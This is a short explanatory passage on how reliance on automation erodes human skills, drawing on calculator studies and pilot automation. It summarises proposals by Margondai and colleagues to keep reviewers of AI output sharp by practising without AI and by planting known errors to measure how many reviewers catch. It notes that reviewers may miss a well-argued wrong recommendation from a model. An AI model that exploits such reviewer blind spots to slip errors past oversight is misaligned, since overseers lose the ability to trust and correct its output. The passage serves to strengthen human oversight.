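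Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' skills. But pilots who rely on automation tend to retain their manual flying skills while getting worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Overseeing AI depends much more on these last three skills than on anything like manual flying, so pilots seem the closer comparison.

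Margondai and colleagues recommend that people regularly practice without AI any skill they want to keep. They also suggest planting known errors in AI output and recording how many the reviewers catch. This would show an employer whether the reviewers were getting worse and provide the human baseline that most oversight studies lack. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, because reviewers who catch every misspelling may still miss a well-argued wrong recommendation.
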